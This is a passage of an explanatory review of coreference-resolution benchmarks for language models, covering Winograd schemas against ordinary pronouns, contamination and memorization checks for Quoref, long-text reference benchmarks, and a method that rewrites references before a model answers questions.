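Llama scored 11 points higher than Maverick on the schemas and six points lower on each set of ordinary pronouns. Maverick led on all six ordinary datasets, and Llama led on the constructed ones except KnowRef, which resembles ordinary text because its sentences are altered from web forums. When Porada and Cheung fine-tuned the smaller Llama on two sets of schema-like problems, the contrast between constructed and ordinary pronouns grew.

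One possible explanation is that language models don't make enough use of gender and number, which don't help with the schemas but often help resolve ordinary pronouns. Porada and Cheung tested this on ARRAU, a collection of news and conversations, by adding statements such as "The grammatical gender of 'Jim' is male" to the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy was 86% without these statements, 87% with gender and 85% with number, so a lack of this information doesn't explain its errors. When the added statement gave the right answer, accuracy rose to 99%, so the model could use statements in this format.

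They suggest another explanation but don't test it. A schema still makes sense if the right name replaces the pronoun, as in "Jim yelled at Kevin because Jim was so upset", which isn't always true of ordinary pronouns. Deciding which name fits best is close to predicting the next word, which language models learn to do in pretraining.

The combined system used Maverick's answer if Maverick had linked the pronoun to more than one other mention, and Llama's answer otherwise. It did at least as well as the better system on all three datasets in the table, although it gained only one or two points. Porada concludes that Maverick is better with entities that a text mentions often, and Llama with those mentioned rarely. Favouring frequently mentioned entities also helped BERT on Quoref, so part of Maverick's lead may come from the same tendency, which usually helps in ordinary text.

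There are reasons not to make too much of the six-point gaps. OntoGUM follows the OntoNotes guidelines, which gave Maverick an advantage, although PreCo's guidelines differ. Some items are also very easy because the wrong candidates were chosen at random. In one from ARRAU, the passage reads, "If you want to wear make-up, use it sparingly", and the candidates for "it" are "you" and "make-up". If a model that can handle Jim and Kevin fails such an item, the cause is probably not an inability to follow references, so some of Llama's errors may come from odd items or annotations.

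Porada and Cheung found that, in 2024, a model's success on Winograd schemas did not show that it was the better choice for ordinary pronouns. They don't claim that language models can't resolve ordinary pronouns, and they expect larger models and better prompts to do better.

### What one coreference score measures

Porada explains such reversals with ideas about measurement from the social sciences, where researchers distinguish what they want to measure, such as intelligence or democracy, from the numbers they can collect. If two thermometers disagree about which of two rooms is warmer, at least one is measuring something other than temperature. He argues that coreference datasets are in a similar position, partly because they define coreference differently.

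He demonstrated this with LingMess, a coreference system he trained separately on OntoNotes and on PreCo. PreCo's annotators link mentions of general terms, and they link a subject to the description that follows "is". OntoNotes usually leaves both unlinked. The scores below are F1 on PreCo's test set, based on how well the system's chain for each mention matches the annotators' chain.

| Mentions in PreCo | LingMess trained on OntoNotes | LingMess trained on PreCo |
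|---|---|---|
| All | 64.2 | 76.3 |
| General terms | 12.0 | 70.5 |
| Subjects and descriptions joined by "is" | 0.8 | 63.7 |

The other rows show that the OntoNotes version was following the OntoNotes guidelines, so the first row alone isn't evidence that it generalises poorly to new texts. Conversely, the PreCo version linked 1,158 subjects with descriptions after "is" in the OntoNotes test set, where the annotators had marked only 12 mentions of this kind.

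Systems can also rank differently on different datasets. Link-Append, which Google researchers built on a 13-billion-parameter language model, beat LingMess on four of five datasets that neither had trained on. It lost on the fifth, a collection of English fiction called LitBank, by 64.3 to 65.5. Porada suggests that LingMess won because it tends to link fewer mentions, and LitBank's annotators marked only certain kinds of mentions.

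Scores can also reflect things other than coreference, such as the strength of the underlying language model. Porada and a colleague rebuilt five coreference systems, using the same language model wherever possible. Most of the improvement reported over five years disappeared, and a design from 2018 came within a point of the newest ones. On Quoref, most of the gain over the first BERT score also came from a stronger language model.

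A single score therefore supports only a narrow claim, such as that Maverick agrees with PreCo's annotators on 94% of a certain kind of pronoun. In places, Porada's thesis treats the definitions as a problem for coreference tests in general, which seems too broad for tests like Quoref. Guidelines differ mostly on general terms, descriptions and the exact boundaries of mentions, whereas annotators would link "his" to "Motteux" under any guidelines. Different definitions also can't fully explain why Llama and Maverick swapped ranks, because that happened on marked pronouns with two candidates. The kind of text and pronoun also affects which system scores higher.

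### What coreference tests are still good for

Porada doesn't recommend giving up these tests. A system that can't tell which expressions refer to the same thing can't represent what a text means, so a clear failure is informative even if a success is not. The tests also need only a judgment about whether two expressions refer to the same thing, which a person can mark and a program can score, so researchers don't have to agree on how a system should represent meaning.

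He recommends that researchers state their definition of coreference, report scores for each kind of reference, and give competing systems the same underlying language model. He would use schemas and ordinary texts together, without treating either as a harder version of the other.

He also favours tests of a single ability that coreference depends on. Working out who was upset in the sentence about Jim and Kevin requires judging which event is more plausible, so he tested whether models rate plausibility consistently. RoBERTa, the 2019 model behind many of the best Quoref scores, was often inconsistent. It might rate a person breathing as very plausible but a dentist breathing as implausible. Later studies found that plausibility ratings from larger models such as GPT-3.5 sometimes matched human ratings more closely than people's ratings matched one another, so the inconsistency may be a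 weakness of older models.

### Experiments designed for people

Psychologists have long used narrow tests of this kind on human readers, varying one feature of a text at a time. Zhang, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Anaphor Resolution in Large Language Models*, gave the texts from three such experiments to five openly available models: GPT-2-XL, Pythia-12B, Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-24B.

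They wanted to know whether a reference that is hard for people is also hard for a model. People take longer to read an anaphor when its antecedent is hard to retrieve. Models have no reading time, so Zhang and colleagues used surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is to the model:

surprisal = −log₂(p)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave the word. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1, and one with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3. In earlier studies, people read words with high surprisal more slowly. Zhang and colleagues also asked each model a question about the antecedent, and another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the answers.

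The first experiment used 16 texts from a 1987 study by the psychologist Edward O'Brien. Each text has four versions. The title either draws attention to the antecedent or doesn't, and the anaphor comes either about six or about 15 sentences after the antecedent. The anaphor should be easiest to resolve when the title highlights a nearby antecedent, hardest when the title doesn't highlight a distant one, and in between for the other two versions.

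The second experiment changed the story while keeping the number of sentences about the same. In one of its 19 texts, a mechanic kicks a metal chair and goes home for a tool, which takes either ten minutes or two hours. Later, he feels foolish for kicking "the metal furniture". People are slower to link the furniture to the chair when more time has passed in the story, or when the characters have moved further away.

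The third experiment changed the objects. The mechanic kicked either a chair, which is a typical piece of furniture, or a stool, which is less typical. He also walked past another piece of furniture, such as a desk, that could be confused with the one he kicked. People have more trouble if the antecedent is atypical and the other piece of furniture is typical.

| What varied | Models whose surprisal had the predicted order | Models whose accuracy had the predicted order |
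|---|---|---|
| Title and number of sentences | GPT-2-XL, Pythia-12B, Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-2-XL |
| Distance and time in the story | Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-2-XL |
| Typical antecedent and typical rival | None | Llama 3.1 8B |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models are sensitive to prominence and distance much as people are, but less so to competition between similar objects. They did not run significance tests because they had so few texts. If the four averages in an experiment came out in random order, the predicted pattern would appear one time in 12, so a match by one model is weak evidence. In the first experiment, four of the five models matched the pattern, which is harder to attribute to chance, although their results are not independent because the models read the same texts and learned from similar data.

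A lower surprisal doesn't prove that a model linked the anaphor to its antecedent. If a title draws attention to an object, later words about that object become easier to predict, whether or not the model works out which earlier mention they refer to. Models' answers to questions about the antecedent are more direct evidence, and they fit the human pattern less well.

On some of these questions, the models differed from people because they were too accurate. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-24B answered nearly all the questions in the first experiment correctly in every version, which left no room for a decline with distance. Only GPT-2-XL, which dates from 2019 and is the oldest and smallest of the five models, became less accurate as predicted. A stronger model may well resolve references more reliably while resembling human readers less.

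People find a prominent antecedent more easily, so part of BERT's advantage on Quoref questions about a passage's main entity could come from those references being easier to resolve, rather than from guessing.

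## Avoiding remembered passages and testing long texts

A large language model may also give the right answer because its training data included the question or the passage. Quoref's training and development questions have been online with their answers since 2019, and its passages come from Wikipedia, which most developers use as training text. A model that has memorized the answer can give it without resolving any pronouns or even reading the passage.

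### Quoref as training data

Developers often train language models on large mixtures of existing datasets, rephrased as plain-English instructions, to teach the models to follow instructions they have never seen. At least two well-known public mixtures include Quoref.

In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) used one of them to train T0, an 11-billion-parameter model. Quoref is in the training data of all three versions of the model. The researchers also chose which saved copy of T0 to keep by its scores on the validation questions of the training datasets. For Quoref, these are presumably the development questions, so T0's score on them is not an independent test.

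The same paper lists coreference resolution among the tasks held out of T0's training. Sanh and colleagues grouped datasets by format, so Quoref counted as question answering and was used in training, and only Winograd-style problems counted as coreference. On WinoGrande, a large set of such problems where guessing gets 50%, T0's median accuracy across differently worded prompts was 60%. The same model without training on the mixture got 51%, so whatever T0 learned from Quoref helped only a little on these problems.

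In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) collected 1,616 tasks with written instructions. They reserved 154 for testing and trained on the rest, except tasks that shared a source dataset with a test task. None of the 154 comes from Quoref, but a copy of the collection on Hugging Face contains a task named "quoref_question_generation", so Quoref must be in the training data. In this task, the model reads a Quoref passage and writes a question about it. For a passage about the critics of an eighteenth-century gallery of Shakespeare paintings, the expected output is the crowdworker's question, which asks for the last name of an essayist who attacked the gallery from the start.

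Wang and colleagues encouraged contributors to reuse the instructions that a dataset's crowdworkers had received. Parmar and colleagues traced the "What is the name" questions to Quoref's instructions, and they note that their findings also matter for models trained on crowdworker instructions.

Training a model on the benchmark's training questions is legitimate, but a high score afterwards doesn't show that the model can follow references without that practice. The development questions are a bigger concern because Ho and colleagues used them to test language models, and a model trained on them could repeat the answers. The test questions are safer because AllenNLP kept them hidden. Developers of the leading models seldom publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't tell which of these questions a model was trained on.

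### Passages the model already knows

Keeping a question hidden gives little protection if the model has already learned the passage. *Memorization* (2025), a study of how closely Meta's Llama models reproduce books, found the highest similarity for widely copied texts such as *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Time Machine*. Many websites copy Wikipedia too. For film plots, a model can answer without having memorized the wording, because reviews and fan pages tell the same story.

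Sanh and colleagues searched their model's pretraining text for passages from the tasks they had kept for testing. One of these tasks was ANLI, in which a model judges whether a statement follows from a premise. They found matches for 337 of 1,000 premises but only six of 1,000 statements, and concluded that a model could not solve ANLI from memory because the statements were new. Memorization is a bigger risk for Quoref because its answers are facts in the passage. A model that has memorized the passage has also memorized the answer, even if the question is new.

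### Asking the questions without the passage

The cheapest check is to ask each question alone. If the model answers correctly far more often than guessing would allow, it is remembering.

*RECON* (2026), which tests how well AI agents combine facts from long case files, used this check to filter its questions. Three models from OpenAI and Google received all 1,604 questions without the files and could decline to answer. *RECON* removed the 190 questions (11.8%) that more than one model answered correctly, leaving 1,414.

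Some correct answers will be lucky guesses. "John" is a reasonable guess for the first name of a nineteenth-century Englishman, so a model could answer the Motteux question without knowing anything about Sandringham. Allowing models to decline doesn't remove this problem. *RepLiQA* (Monteiro, Noël and colleagues, 2024) gave models questions that a document could not answer and told them to say so. The models declined less often without a document than with one.

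A model that answers wrongly may still remember the text. For example, the question about who has until New Year's Eve to perform a hit doesn't name the film, so a model might know the plot well but recognise it only when the passage mentions Frankie and his employers.

Filtering also changes the benchmark by removing questions about famous people and events first. It lowers the scores that the models used for filtering get without the passage, and *RECON* acknowledges that these scores are too low by construction. Quoref's use of an adversary model was similarly unfair to BERT.

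### Renaming people and places

A tester can also keep the passage and change the names in it. If John Motteux becomes "Thomas Kell" everywhere, a model that reads the passage should answer "Thomas". An answer of "John" would be strong evidence that the model remembered the original, because that name is no longer in the text. An extractive model can't make this mistake because it only copies answers from the passage, so testers have to look for a drop in its score.

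If a model's score drops after a name is replaced, the model may have relied on remembered information, or the new name may be harder to process. Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, separated these causes by replacing the name in the answer with three kinds of name. Some were answers to other questions in the same test set, which are about as familiar as the originals. Others came from databases such as US name records, and the rest were random strings such as "Uqlcs". A program made each change in the passage, the question and the reference answer.

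| Benchmark | Original names, EM | Names from the same test set | Names from databases | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 81.2 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 76.9 |
| Natural Questions | 64.4 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| HotpotQA | 60.0 | 56.8 | 54.9 | 49.5 |
| SearchQA | 69.5 | 53.6 | 50.2 | 23.6 |
| TriviaQA | 73.4 | 59.0 | 50.4 | 25.4 |

The scores are for BERT, fine-tuned on each benchmark. The drop in score when the original names are replaced with other names from the test set estimates how much BERT relied on knowing the particular person or place. This drop is about two to three points on SQuAD, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and 14 to 16 on SearchQA and TriviaQA. Any further drop comes from unfamiliar names.

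Yan and colleagues attribute the gap between benchmarks to how they were built. Crowdworkers marked the answers in SQuAD, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. SearchQA and TriviaQA were built by automatically matching trivia questions to web pages, some of which don't support the answer, so a model trained on them learns to rely on facts it memorized in pretraining. Yan and colleagues did not test Quoref, but its questions were written from its passages, so a BERT model trained on it would probably lose little accuracy in the same test. We can't assume this of today's language models, which have memorized far more.

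Unfamiliar names can lower a model's score a lot. BERT scored 9.8 points lower on TriviaQA with people's names from China than with names from the United States. *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (Siro and Ajayi, 2023) put African names into SQuAD and found that people's names were especially difficult for the models. Yan and colleagues had found place names hardest, so the effect evidently depends on the names chosen. A tester can control for this effect by making the same replacements in a newly written text. The model can't remember that text, so any drop in its score is due to the names.

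Renaming is riskier in a coreference test than in an ordinary one. A new name has to fit the gender of the pronouns, so Yan and colleagues replaced men's first names with other men's names and women's with other women's. Even so, in a sample of 30, they judged only 87% of the substitutions of people's names correct. Nicknames and descriptions are harder to change consistently. In one Quoref passage, Beyoncé's surname appears only as part of her father's name, so a program that gave the two people unrelated new names would make the question about her last name unanswerable.

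### Writing questions on new texts

The most reliable way to rule out memory is to write a text that no model has seen. Monteiro and colleagues had people in India write 17,954 documents of about 1,000 words on imaginary events, people and places, with five questions each. In one, a ransomware attack hits the fictional Greenfield University. The researchers compared 18 models on a fifth of this material and on TriviaQA, whose supporting documents come from Wikipedia.

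Monteiro and colleagues measured recall, which doesn't penalise extra words. All 18 models did better on TriviaQA than on the invented documents, though the difference was small for a few, including Llama 3 8B. Cohere's Command R+ had only half the recall on the invented documents that it had on TriviaQA. When they took the documents away from some of the models, recall barely changed on TriviaQA but was poor on the invented set. The models evidently knew many of the TriviaQA answers already.

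The gap between the two benchmarks probably overstates the role of memory. TriviaQA answers are mostly short names, while the reference answers for the invented documents start with the main fact and may add details, so a model that gives only the main fact loses recall on the longer ones. Comparing scores with and without the documents gives better evidence because the questions stay the same.

New material is also expensive, and it doesn't stay new. Each document with its five questions cost 620 rupees in worker pay, or about $1.50 per question, twice what Quoref's creators paid. Monteiro and colleagues planned to release the documents in five batches between June 2024 and June 2025, so the training data of models trained in 2026 could include all of them.

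The questions about these documents test reading in general. Their writers worked from summaries and were not told to make readers link two mentions of the same entity, so a coreference test on new texts would still need rules like those for Quoref.

### Why length makes reference harder

A Quoref passage has about 384 tokens, while a novel can have several hundred times as many. A longer text usually has more characters, so "he" or "the minister" could refer to more people. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) describes two further difficulties. One name can refer to several people, as "Obama" can mean Barack or Michelle, and one entity can have several names, as "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" can mean the same team. Both become more likely as a text grows.

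The gap between mentions also grows in longer texts, mainly between names and descriptions. A character may be "the merchant" in one chapter and "Motteux" in another, so a reader who wants to know what the merchant did has to connect passages that may share no words. Pronouns are less affected because writers seldom use "he" many pages after the last use of the name.

*IRC-Bench* (2026) cites NoLiMa, a benchmark in which models became much worse at finding a fact in a long text when the question and the relevant sentence shared no words. *IRC-Bench* itself uses personal reminiscences that hint at a person, place or event without naming it. The model has to use outside knowledge to identify what is meant, so remembering is part of the task rather than a flaw in the test.

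### Finding every document that mentions something

Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Ref-Long*, tested 13 models on a different long-text skill. The model receives a set of numbered documents and has to list all those that refer to a given item. The benchmark has three parts:

- **Penguins.** The documents are essays of about 1,000 tokens with unrelated sentences inserted, such as one stating that a little penguin counted 12 stars. The model has to list every document with a given number of stars. In the hardest version, each document has five such sentences with numbers below 20, so a number turns up in about six of 24 documents.
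- **News.** GPT-4o wrote documents that each include several short statements about a news topic, sometimes slightly reworded. The model has to find every document that includes a given statement.
- **Citations.** The model receives 8 to 20 computer science papers and has to list those that cite a given paper.

An answer counts as correct only if it lists exactly the right documents. The table gives the percentage of tasks the larger models got right, with 100 tasks in each column.

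| Model | Penguins, hardest, 24 documents | News, 8 documents | News, 56 documents | Citations, 8 papers | Citations, 20 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19 | 71 | 8 | 66 | 17 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9 | 78 | 10 | 52 | 20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7 | 70 | 1 | 45 | 14 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5 | 55 | 1 | 55 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4 | 77 | 4 | 26 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4 | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
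| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2 | 77 | 6 | 34 | 25 |

The six smaller models solved none of the hardest penguin tasks or the longest news tasks, and at most 1% of the longest citation tasks. Two doctoral students did 50 of the hardest penguin tasks, taking about two minutes per task, and got 92% right, while GPT-4o got 14% right on the same tasks.

These scores understate how accurately the models judged individual documents, because a single mistake in 24 documents fails the task. If mistakes were independent, a model that judged 93.3% of documents correctly would get about 19% of the tasks right, which is GPT-4o's score. The students would have needed to judge more than 99% of documents correctly to reach their score.

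The penguin tasks have little to do with coreference. A simple text search would solve them, but the difficulty is keeping track of what appeared where. When Wu, Gu and colleagues told GPT-4o to build a list of numbers and their documents as it read, its score rose from 19% to 34%. The same instruction lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score from 4% to 1%. GPT-4o's mistakes on these tasks were mostly omissions.

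The news tasks come closer to testing coreference because the model has to recognise a reworded statement. In about half of its wrong answers on these tasks, GPT-4o listed all the right documents plus some about something else, apparently because it confused similar statements, much as a reader might confuse two merchants.

The citation scores may also partly reflect memory of the papers. Qwen 2.5 72B beat GPT-4o on the 20-paper tasks, although it was well behind on the penguins. Wu, Gu and colleagues suspect that it had seen some of the papers in training, since the papers date from 2024 and Qwen came out that September, but they didn't check by running the tasks without the papers. All 13 models date from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to how well the best models of late 2026 handle long texts.

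### Replacing references before asking

If distant references are the obstacle, software could resolve them before the model reads the text. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Context Gaps*, tried this with a method called LQCA (Long Question Coreference Adaptation). It uses Maverick, the coreference system that beat Llama on ordinary pronouns in Porada and Cheung's comparison, and works in four steps:

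1. Cut the text into overlapping pieces of up to 512 tokens and have Maverick find the coreference chains in each piece.
2. Combine the results. For each pair of mentions, the score is the number of pieces in which Maverick linked them, divided by the number of pieces that contain both. If two mentions never share a piece, multiply the scores along a path of mentions that connects them, and use the path with the highest product. Link the pair if the score is above 0.9.
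3. Choose a representative for each chain, which is its most frequent wording that isn't a pronoun, or the earliest if there is a tie.
4. Replace every mention in the chain with the representative, then give the model the new text and the question.

The threshold is strict over long distances because the scores of successive links are multiplied. Two links of 0.95 give just over 0.90, which is enough, but a third lowers the product to 0.86. A text with many doubtful links will therefore keep separate chains for the same person. Maverick also follows the OntoNotes guidelines, so if a speaker says "My mother was Thelma Wahl", the chain would probably be represented by "My mother" instead of her name.

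Liu and colleagues tested five models on nine sets of questions and summaries from three long-text benchmarks. The gains below are in points, relative to the same model's score on the original text. The summaries and the long-range questions are scored with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap. The next four rows use accuracy, and the last three use F1.

| Task | o1-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
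|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of scientific papers | +5.0 | +4.1 | +1.6 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| Long-range questions | +3.3 | +2.7 | +2.8 | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| TOEFL | +3.2 | +2.4 | +3.1 | +3.4 | +4.1 |
| QuALITY | +2.5 | +3.1 | +1.5 | +2.0 | +1.3 |
| Coursera | +1.8 | +5.0 | +8.0 | +2.9 | +3.0 |
| SFiction | −0.7 | +1.4 | −0.4 | −2.0 | −1.3 |
| HotpotQA | +7.6 | +7.5 | +7.8 | +1.7 | +0.9 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | +7.3 | +5.6 | +5.5 | +2.2 | +3.1 |
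| MuSiQue | −1.3 | +0.7 | +0.9 | +1.5 | +1.3 |
| Average | +3.2 | +3.6 | +3.4 | +1.4 | +1.3 |

The three OpenAI models gained more than the two small open ones. The OpenAI models improved the most on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, where the model has to combine facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. Scores on MuSiQue, which has the same format, barely improved. Four of the five models did worse on SFiction, a set of questions about science fiction, although stories are full of characters and pronouns.

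### Resolved references or an easier search

Liu and colleagues take the gains as evidence that unclear references stop models from understanding long texts. The replacements may instead make the relevant sentence easier to find. In the Sandringham passage, LQCA would turn "his close friend, Emily Lamb" into something like "John Motteux close friend, Emily Lamb". A model could then answer by matching words, the shortcut that Quoref's creators tried to rule out.

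To check whether the links had to be correct, Liu and colleagues deliberately replaced 5% of the mentions wrongly. GPT-4o's score on TOEFL fell from 91.0 to 82.5, below its 88.6 on the original text. On HotpotQA it fell from 71.7 to 68.8 but stayed above the original 64.1. The method therefore depends on correct links and doesn't help just by repeating names. This fits both explanations, since a wrong name would mislead a model whether it was searching or following a reference.

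Other results support the search explanation. When Liu and colleagues cut the text into pieces that didn't overlap, so that LQCA could not merge chains between them, performance was similar in most tests. Most of the gain must then have come from references within 512 tokens, where models should need the least help. On the Coursera questions, GPT-4o gained 6.1 points when the answer was in the middle fifth of the text, which models tend to overlook. Naming people and things more often there would make the answer easier to notice.

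However, when Liu and colleagues also gave the models pieces of the original text that a search program had matched to the question, GPT-4o's average fell from 60.2 to 57.7. If finding the right sentence were the only problem, this should have helped. But the program may have missed sentences that contain a pronoun where the question has a name, so the result is inconclusive.

A cleaner experiment would give the model the original text with the relevant sentence marked and every pronoun left in place. If marking the sentence raised the score as much as LQCA does, the model could already resolve the reference and had only failed to find the sentence. If the model still answered "Emily" with the Lamb sentence marked, but answered "John" once "his" was replaced with "John Motteux", the unresolved pronoun caused the error.
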